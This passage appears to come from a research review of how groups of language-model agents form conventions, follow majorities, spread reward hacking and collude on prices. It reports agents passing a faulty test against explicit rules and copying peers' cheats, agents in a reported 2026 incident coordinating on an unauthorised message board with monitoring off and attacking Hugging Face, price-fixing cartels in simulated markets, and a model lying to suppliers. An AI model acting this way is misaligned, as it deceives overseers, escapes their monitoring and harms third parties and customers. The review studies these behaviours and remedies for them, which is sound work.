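To find out how, the researchers followed Llama 3.1 70B in games with only two names, Q and M. Agents with no record of past interactions chose M 50.8% of the time, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance. After one success, agents repeated the name 99.4% of the time, and after one failure they switched 97.3% of the time. These rates were nearly the same for both names, so choices were still balanced in the second interaction.

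The balance ended in the third interaction. Agents that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Across all the common histories, agents now chose M 56% of the time. M therefore matched more often, so more agents used it, and all 40 runs ended with M.

The table gives results for all four models with the same two names. The last two columns show how many committed agents, which always use the other name, were needed to overturn a settled convention.

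| Model | First choices for M | Runs that settled on M | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

The Llama 3 results are evidence against the idea that an initial preference too small for the test to detect decided the outcome, because the agents chose M slightly less often at the start and still settled on it every time. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a split of 26 to 14 is compatible with no preference, so the collective bias with these names is clear only for the Llama models.

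Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that this bias is hard to deduce from agents in isolation, which is true if a test looks only at first choices. But the asymmetry lies in how a single agent responds to certain histories, so a tester could find it by giving one agent made-up histories. Some of the same researchers later did something similar in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025). They measured how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups. The simulations closely matched groups of real language-model agents.

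### How few can overturn a convention?

In comparable experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to overturn a convention. Among the agents, the threshold ranged from 2% to 67%. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that all started with Q switched to M without any committed agents. The threshold depends on both the model and the convention, and a convention that forms easily tends to be hard to overturn.

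Committed agents can change a group's established name by making it fail. In a settled group, every agent's record contains only successes. Each meeting with a committed agent adds a failure, and after enough failures, ordinary agents begin to try the other name and then match one another with it. Below the threshold, they return to the old name. All four models are old, and the exact percentages depend on the set-up. The Llama 3 agents had a shorter record and were in larger groups than the others, so the gap between 2% and 67% doesn't come from the models alone.

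Group size affects which convention agents adopt. In the simulations by Flint and colleagues, the outcome became more predictable as groups grew, for every model and pair of words. Groups of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" 63% of the time at the smallest size shown, then 72%, 98% and 100% as the group grew. A small group can settle on the less favoured word by luck. If 24 agents choose by tossing coins, the share choosing one word typically differs from half by about ten percentage points, but with 10,000 agents it differs by only half a point. Luck therefore matters less in a large group, and even a slight bias in how agents respond can decide the result.

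The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, so a test on a small group can miss a bias that would decide the outcome in a large one. Groups using different models can also settle on opposite words. Choosing between "her" and "his", groups using Qwen and Phi models settled on "her", while groups using GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although their agents' first choices were nearly the same.

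### A thousand agents and a magnet

Agents can also reach agreement without any reward for matching. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave agents a choice between two meaningless options, such as "k" and "z". Half of the group started with each. The software then picked one agent at a time, gave it a list of everyone else's current choices and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and the researchers never asked them to agree.

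Most of the ten models tended to follow the majority. Let m be the majority's lead as a share of the group, so that a split of 30 to 20 gives m = 0.2. The chance that the next agent chooses the majority option is about

P = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × m)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function and β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If β is 0, each agent in effect tosses a coin. If β is 1, an agent chooses an option with 60% support about 60% of the time, so the majority doesn't grow. If β is 3, it does so 77% of the time, and the majority grows until nearly everyone agrees.

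Physicists use the same equation in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, where each atom points up or down and is pushed towards the average direction of the others. β corresponds to the inverse of temperature. At high temperatures (low β), heat keeps the atoms pointing both ways, and at low temperatures (high β) they line up. The comparison lets researchers use known results about magnets to predict when a group will agree, but it doesn't explain why a language model follows a majority.

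A larger group needs a stronger majority force to reach complete agreement. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent chooses the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β), or 0.25% if β is 3. On average, that means 0.12 dissenters at any time in a group of 50, but 2.5 in a group of 1,000. The expected number stays below one only if β is greater than ½ × ln N, where N is the size of the group. That threshold is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

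For most models, β also fell as the group grew. Complete agreement became impractical beyond about 30 agents with Llama 3 70B, 80 with GPT-4o and 1,000 with GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. The agents could count options in long lists about as well as in short ones, so miscounting probably doesn't explain the weaker pull in larger groups. Group size does not prevent agreement in the naming game, perhaps because each agent has information only from its own last few interactions, however large the group is.

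De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with the 150 to 300 people in typical informal human groups. The comparison is loose because the researchers did not test people on the same task, and every agent received a complete list of the others' choices. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, none of which the experiment included. The task also did not require agents to divide work or resist a majority that was wrong.

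### When the majority is wrong

When agents choose between meaningful options, following the majority can keep a group in a position its members would not otherwise choose. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" consistently moved to self-identification. But when 90% of the agents started with biological sex classification, nearly every group stayed with it. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", however, the groups moved to renewable energy from every starting point.

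Temporary pressure can therefore have a lasting effect. In one run on the gender question, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion, then removed them after the group had switched. The original 50 did not switch back. The article describes such intruders as few, but 35 is 41% of the combined group. It calls the result misalignment because the group departs from the model's usual preference, but such a departure is not necessarily harmful or mistaken.

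Conformity can help on questions with a right answer. In *Physics of Agents*, Zou (2026) analysed more than 10,000 communities of agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions. Communication made them more accurate on mathematics questions, because agents with the correct answer had the strongest influence on the others. Groups that discussed political statements often drifted towards the political right. The agents could recognise a good argument on the mathematics questions, but that ability helps less when a group agrees before it has heard all the evidence, as in the hidden-profile tasks.

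### Copying a cheat

An agent can also learn a forbidden shortcut from a peer's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade code written just to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. The study counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

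Agents working in teams could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software automatically labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it didn't. Of the agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That contrast overstates the effect of the example, because the agents in these teams were not randomly assigned to see a cheat. Some problems may have been easier to cheat on. In other experiments, Vaid controlled what agents saw. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

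| What the agent had in view | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| The task and a sentence saying that code passing the tests is accepted | 44% |
| A record with one accepted cheat | 96% |
| A record with a cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The second row shows how cheating began. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Vaid's next experiment traced this cheating to the sentence about acceptance, although he describes it as emerging spontaneously in teams. The sentence raised cheating just as much in agents without teammates, and without it, only 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated.

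Seeing one accepted cheat also raised the rate of cheating from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. So cheating doesn't always spread, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

The examples may have worked for two reasons. An accepted cheat suggests that the rule isn't enforced, and it also shows the agent how to pass the test. Agents copied the same code less often when the record did not show it as accepted, which supports the first explanation. The second would explain why many agents copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected.

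Most of the effect came from having an accepted example in context, and a smaller part came from the example being a teammate's. When Vaid presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with all 84 when it was presented as a teammate's.

Cheating could carry over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. Only 32% did so when the first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% compared with 32%). Starting a new context may be an easy way to limit the spread.

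### Through a network of 256

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could read its six neighbours' latest code, without labels. One scripted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents with none.

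The scripted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 unscripted agents, but 11% of those agents cheated in the first round after it, so most of them must have started some other way. Honest failures may have prompted some of the cheating. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none when the record was empty. Cheating also depended heavily on the problem, as none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second one.

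Warnings worked better before a cheat had been accepted. After an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record showed as accepted. In another experiment with unlabelled work, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. A single warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings to 2. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings reach the team before it is accepted. He did not test whether removing a rejected cheat from the record would stop the copying.

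All of these experiments used programming problems with a faulty test, and most used one model and planted the first instance of cheating. They show that an accepted example of cheating can cause agents to cheat, but not how often a first instance appears and spreads in ordinary work.

### Coordination across separate test runs

Agents coordinated against their developers' intentions in two incidents in 2026. In the larger one, OpenAI agents that should have been working separately on a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. In the other incident, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate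 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute, as Anderson reports.

There is some direct evidence of copying. OpenAI published reasoning in which an agent gave "peers doing it" as a reason for continuing the attack, and agents used techniques that others had shared. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always show what caused its behaviour. Anderson also notes that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Their peers' conduct may therefore have encouraged them to go further without having prompted them to start.

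The agents' similarity probably contributed too. They faced the same kind of obstacle, and copies of one model would tend to look for similar ways around it. OpenAI once cleared the message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. Anderson found no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the group, which could mean that the agents influenced one another or that they were all inclined to behave this way.

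The public evidence isn't enough to determine how much each cause contributed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) comes from three people who spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and it covers events from 26 June to 13 July. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

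The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these evaluations and was using models that refused fewer hacking requests than normal. In late August, Anderson wrote that it was still unclear how much safety training the models had received. To tell whether the agents copied each other or acted alike because they were already similar, investigators would need to compare these runs with others in which the same agents faced the same evaluation but could not find the message board.

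## Do pricing agents collude without being told to?

Copies of one model that sell competing products may also end up acting together by keeping prices high. They can do this without secret messages because each seller can usually see what the others charge.

The competitive price, also called the one-shot Nash price, is the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. The joint-profit price is what a single owner of all the firms would charge to maximize total profit. Under tacit collusion, rivals keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement, because each expects the others to punish undercutting.

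### When can a high price last?

Suppose two shops sell the same lamp to 100 customers a day. Each lamp costs the shops $10, and the customers will pay up to $20 but always choose the cheaper shop. If both shops charge well above $10, either can take all the customers by charging a cent less than the other. The competitive price is therefore about $10, and the shops earn almost nothing. The joint-profit price, which maximizes their combined profit, is $20. If they split the customers equally at that price, each shop earns $500 a day.

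If both shops charge $20, one that cuts its price to $19.99 earns about $1,000 that day. But if the other shop responds by selling at cost forever, the first earns nothing after that day. Whether undercutting is worthwhile depends on the seller's patience factor, δ, which sets how much the next round's profit counts compared with this round's, as in Rubinstein's model of bargaining.

With n equal sellers and a total profit of Π per round, each seller earns Π/n per round while the high price lasts. The value of that income today is

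(Π/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (Π/n) / (1 − δ).

Undercutting earns about Π once and nothing afterwards. The high price can therefore last if (Π/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ Π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The minimum is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.88 for eight. With more sellers, each gets a smaller share of the high profit and gains more by taking the whole market.

When prices change often, sellers are usually patient enough. A shop that values a dollar next year at 90 cents has a δ of 0.9997 from one day to the next, which would satisfy the condition even with 3,000 sellers. But meeting the condition means only that a high price can last. Charging $10 every day is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are. To collude tacitly, sellers must settle on a high price without discussing it and notice when somebody undercuts. *Institutional AI* (2026) points out that automated pricing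 speeds up monitoring and retaliation, and cites 2016 research that found repricing programs widespread on Amazon.

### GPT-4 as a seller

In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs could learn to keep prices high without being told to cooperate. The programs used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how profitable each price is in each situation. They learned to answer a competitor's price cut with cuts of their own and then return to the high price. But such programs need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them. Language models don't need to be trained for a particular market.

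In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market. Two firms each sell a product that costs 1 unit of money to make. Some customers prefer one product and some the other, so the cheaper firm doesn't win everyone. The competitive price is 1.47, and the price that maximises the firms' joint profit is 1.92. In each of 300 rounds, an agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The agents couldn't communicate, and nobody told them how customers would respond to prices or that the competitor was software.

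At the joint-profit price each firm earns 33.75 per round, compared with 22.29 at the competitive price. A firm that undercuts by the best amount earns about 41.2 for one round. If the punishment is a permanent return to the competitive price, the high price can last when

δ ≥ (41.2 − 33.75) / (41.2 − 22.29) = 0.39.

This is lower than 0.5 because undercutting wins only some of the other firm's customers.

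Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, running each 21 times. In both, they told the agent to maximise long-run profit. In the profit prompt, they added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the undercutting prompt, they suggested trying aggressive options and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With the profit prompt, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the joint-profit price, and total profits came close to the maximum. The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds for some of the other tests.

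| | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt, told to prefer earlier profit | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Joint-profit benchmark | 1.92 | 33.8 |

The prompts differed in emphasis more than in information. When the researchers asked new agents whether a lower price would usually sell more, agents with either prompt said yes all 20 times. A seller could therefore raise prices with a harmless-looking sentence in the prompt.

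Telling agents to prefer earlier profit made almost no difference to prices. Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that the high prices are robust, but the instruction didn't say how strong the preference should be. An agent that cares slightly less about later rounds still has a discount factor δ far above 0.39, so the theory doesn't predict a price drop.

The researchers also looked for evidence that agents were trying to avoid retaliation. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers reset runs to an earlier round, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. The price rose by 0.039 on average, a little under a tenth of the gap between the two benchmarks. The procedure also erased the agent's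 notes on what it had learned, but this can't explain the whole effect, because inserting sentences about undercutting in the same way lowered prices by 0.038.

The agents also tended to follow each other's prices. When the competitor's price was 0.10 lower in one round, an agent with the profit prompt set its price about 0.01 lower in the next. With the undercutting prompt, the effect was about a fifth as large. Fish and colleagues interpret this as a pattern of rewards and punishments.

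### Sellers that can talk

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on markets of three to eight agents that all paid the same wholesale price of 10 and each maximised its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, though nobody had told them to. In the first round, one warned that a price war would destroy everyone's margin and offered to coordinate "who covers which niches". By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices, which is ordinary price-fixing.

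Without a private channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is weaker, because sellers with identical costs would also end up at similar prices if they competed fiercely. Anthropic gives no price levels, so we can't tell whether the agents matched at a price that is good for customers, such as 10.01, or one that isn't, such as 15. Communication doesn't always help agents cooperate. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate all defected at the same time and lowered their total reward.

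Agents have also agreed on minimum prices in a simulated auction with three buyers and three sellers. According to *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, all the models tested formed cartels through the message channel.

The longest such contest is Vending-Bench Arena, run by the AI testing company Andon Labs. Each model manages a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year, tries to make as much money as it can, and may email its competitors. In an early game, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel, according to Futurism. In a later set of games, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it, according to Vending Times (2026). Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against it, but later proposed minimum prices and a division of products. TechRepublic's *Claude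 Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also broke 11 truces, while the GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one.

The theory predicts broken truces like these when sellers can promise a high price but don't punish undercutting. The agents' emails show that they tried to fix prices, but such an agreement hurts customers only while the agents keep to it.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, while the newer Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about 30 times and never took part. Its opponents, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, did not collude either. The change of opponents may explain part of the difference, but it doesn't explain why Opus 5.5 repeatedly considered collusion and decided against it. Asking a capable model to make money therefore doesn't inevitably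 lead it to form cartels. Opus 5.5 did still lie to suppliers about prices.

### Does anyone punish a price cut?

Prices can stay high without any threat of punishment. A seller might always charge twice its cost, or underestimate how many customers it would gain by undercutting. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tested for punishment directly by forcing one seller to undercut.

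The researchers pause a simulated market and copy it, including the agents' histories and the random numbers that affect their next choices. In one copy, the software overrides one firm's decision for one round and cuts its price, while the other copy runs unchanged. Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the software cuts one firm's price to 1.63. The response is 1 if the rival matches the whole cut, charging 1.63 in the next round of that copy but 1.81 in the unchanged one. The response is 0 if the rival charges 1.81 in both.

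A seller that cares only about current profit also lowers its price somewhat when a rival becomes cheaper, so a price cut in response to a rival's isn't necessarily punishment. In this market, such a seller would lower its price by 0.29 to 0.44 times the rival's cut. Tran and Yu therefore look for a larger response than this, and check whether the firm that undercut ends up worse off over the following rounds. The test detected punishment by Q-learning programs, which are known to punish. They responded with a cut 1.3 times as large as the original, and undercutting them lost money.

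Nine language-model agents set prices without special training or instructions, and only GPT-5.2 punished undercutting. It matched a 10% price cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only 2 of 8 sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

Many of the other models seemed to fix on particular numbers. When the researchers multiplied the currency by ten, a consistent strategy would have led to prices exactly ten times as high, but in six of seven tests with open models, prices moved relative to the benchmarks.

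Tran and Yu's results weaken some of the evidence from Fish and colleagues. An open model instructed to consider only the current round had no reason to punish a rival, but it still tended to follow its rival's past prices, and more strongly than GPT-4 had. A correlation between the firms' prices therefore doesn't show that either was enforcing a cartel. Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, so it's still unclear whether the original agents would have punished a price cut.

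Agents' writing also did not reliably indicate how they would behave. Open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. Reading agents' reasoning may therefore not reveal collusion. Lee and Park (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Faithful yet Collusive* after testing nine models.

Tran and Yu then trained a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, by rewarding it for profit against different opponents. After training, they paired each agent with a copy of itself. The table describes typical agents from each kind of training.

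| Opponent in training | What the agent learned | Profit with its copy (competitive = 1) | Response to a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copies | Add a fixed markup | About 1.05 | 0 |
| A rival that copied its last price | Charge twice the cost | 1.50 | 0 |
| A rival that often undercut it | Charge twice the cost and match cuts | 1.49 | 1 |

An agent trained against the copying rival had learned that undercutting was unprofitable, because that rival always copied the lower price. Paired with its own copy, it kept its price high to avoid a punishment that the copy would never carry out. From the outside, this pair looked like two agents trained against the undercutting rival, since both pairs charged the same prices and made almost the same profits. But undercutting by 10% was profitable against an agent from the first pair and costly against an agent from the second.

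Even the agents that matched price cuts enforced high prices only weakly. Undercutting by 5% or less was still profitable, and the copies held a high price and made a 10% cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs. The trained models were also tiny by current standards. The test used cuts that lasted one round, so it would miss a seller that waits for several low prices before retaliating.

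Whether pricing agents "collude" therefore depends on the definition. Many do under the definition of Fish and colleagues, which covers any above-competitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design, but few do under that of Tran and Yu, which requires punishment. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that high prices harm consumers whatever causes them. They are right, but the cause affects which remedy will work. If nobody punishes undercutting, a seller that tries a lower price could find it more profitable, and the high price would collapse. A seller that was punished would instead learn to stop undercutting.

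### Unlike sellers

Most of these markets had identical agents, but real competitors may buy their software from different companies. Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers, mainly using the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made agents patient or short-sighted by telling them how far ahead to maximise profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
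| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The results for patience and data fit the theory. An impatient seller has little reason to fear later punishment for undercutting, and one that can't see its rival's past prices may not notice when the rival undercuts it. Patience had a much larger effect here than in the test by Fish and colleagues, probably because these agents received definite time horizons instead of a vague preference for earlier profit.

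The high price with three sellers is less surprising given that prices had more room to rise. In Fish and colleagues' market, the price that maximises joint profit is 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 46% above it with three. The drop with four and five sellers is harder to explain by patience alone, since the required δ rises only from 0.67 to 0.8 and all the agents had the same instructions. Larger groups took longer to settle on a shared price, and the group of five never settled on one.

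Other models can keep prices high in larger groups. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested markets of four sellers using cheap models from four companies, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each combination. It measured how much of the gap between competitive and joint profits the sellers captured.

| Four copies of | Share of the extra profit |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
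| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | None |

GPT-5 nano's prices drifted above even the level that would maximize the sellers' joint profit. Customers were overcharged, but sales fell and the sellers gained nothing from it. A regulator that looked only at profits would miss the harm to customers.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Markets that included Gemini, which started with the highest prices, were more collusive than markets where each of their models competed only with copies of itself. Markets that included Claude, which lowered its prices when competitors did, were less collusive by the same comparison. Only markets with all four models were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Keppo and colleagues suggest that policies promoting different algorithms could protect competition, but Lee's results show that this depends on which algorithms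 a market combines.

In the mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini did more than the others to keep prices high, but DeepSeek and Claude charged a few cents less and took its customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini cut its price in response to only about one in five new undercuts. Prices could therefore stay high even though Gemini rarely punished rivals for undercutting it.

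### Warnings, damages and a new competitor

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used DeepSeek-V3.1 to repeat Fish and colleagues' experiment and tested three remedies for collusion. Without the remedies, 76% of runs with the profit prompt ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% exceeded the price that maximises joint profit. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the competitive price even without the remedies, so there was little collusion to reduce.

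The simplest remedy was a warning in the prompt, which reduced prices but not to the competitive level. Evidence from other studies is mixed. Lee reports that in the *Institutional AI* experiments, where sellers chose quantities instead of prices, an external enforcement system reduced collusion but a ban in the prompt did not. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion.

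Garra's next remedy subtracted expected damages from the agents' profits. For example, if a seller overcharges customers by $200 in total, has a 10% chance of getting caught and would then owe triple damages, its expected damages are 0.1 × 3 × $200 = $60. Expected damages rise with the overcharge, so the seller has a reason to lower its price. A fixed fine doesn't have this effect, because a seller that is already colluding owes the same amount however high its price is. With expected damages, prices under the profit prompt fell close to the competitive level, and the difference between the two prompts was no longer significant.

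Adding another active seller had the largest effect, pushing prices under both prompts below the competitive benchmark for the enlarged market. Customers would benefit at first, but the low prices might not last once sellers noticed that they could earn more without coordinating.

Garra describes the evidence as preliminary. Damages are also much easier to apply in a simulation, where the researcher wrote the demand formula and can calculate the competitive price exactly. A real regulator would have to estimate that price.

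### Laws about agreements

Competition law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to raise prices. If the owners of two petrol stations agree on a price by telephone, a prosecutor can look for records of the call. But drivers may pay just as much without any agreement between the owners, if each watches the other's sign and decides not to undercut.

Lawmakers can't easily close this gap by banning high prices or responses to rivals. To enforce a ban on high prices, a court would need to know the competitive price, which changes with costs and demand. Sellers also respond to rivals in competitive markets. In Tran and Yu's baseline, a firm that maximises only its current profit still follows part of a rival's price cut.

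Pricing agents may keep prices high without any person having intended it. Fish and colleagues describe merchants who have no wish to collude and who each tell a model to maximise profit. A merchant might even ask the model whether it would help form a cartel, and GPT-4 answered such a question with a firm no. The merchants could all act in good faith and still charge prices well above the competitive level.

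Keppo and colleagues quote a senior US Justice Department official who warned in 2025 of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". In May 2026, Daniel Glad, a senior US official in criminal antitrust enforcement, told a conference that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody understands how its pricing technology works. Fish and colleagues quote him as saying, "'The model did it' is not compliance." These statements do not settle whether a company breaks the law if its model keeps prices high without contacting any competitor.

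Authorities have a clearer target when competitors share information. The Justice Department's case against RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords, focused on data sharing. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, limiting one agent's access to past prices reduced the price increase from 22% to 7%, which supports targeting data sharing. But those data were competitors' prices, which many shops have to display, so hiding them from sellers would often mean hiding them from customers too.

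Agents that agree on minimum prices by email, as in Vending-Bench Arena, come closer to what the law already covers because there is a written agreement. A court would still have to decide whether that agreement binds companies that knew nothing about it. For cases without messages, Lee's results suggest that a law punishing whichever firm led prices upwards would often penalise a seller that gained less than its followers.

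### From simulated markets to real ones

The experiments show that some language models keep prices high without being told to, but they don't show how often this happens in real markets. In most of the experiments, the number of sellers was small and fixed, costs never changed, and every agent saw every price after each round. Real sellers may offer secret discounts, and a firm that loses customers may not know whether a rival undercut it or demand fell. Fish and colleagues still found high prices when they added random changes in demand, but those changes were small. High prices also attract new competitors, whose entry was the strongest remedy in Garra's tests.

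Real companies can limit what an agent may charge or require a person to approve its prices. These controls might prevent a cartel, but managers could approve high prices because they are profitable. Laboratory markets may understate the risk of collusion because they block communication, whereas agents with email or a shared message board can make explicit agreements.

The best evidence from a real market concerns older software. Lee cites a 2024 study of German petrol stations, which found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. Automated pricing can therefore cost real customers money, but the study doesn't show whether the stations punished undercutting or whether language models would have the same effect. Airlines, including Delta, have begun using generative AI to set some fares, but Keppo and colleagues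 note that such systems are too new to have produced large-scale public data.
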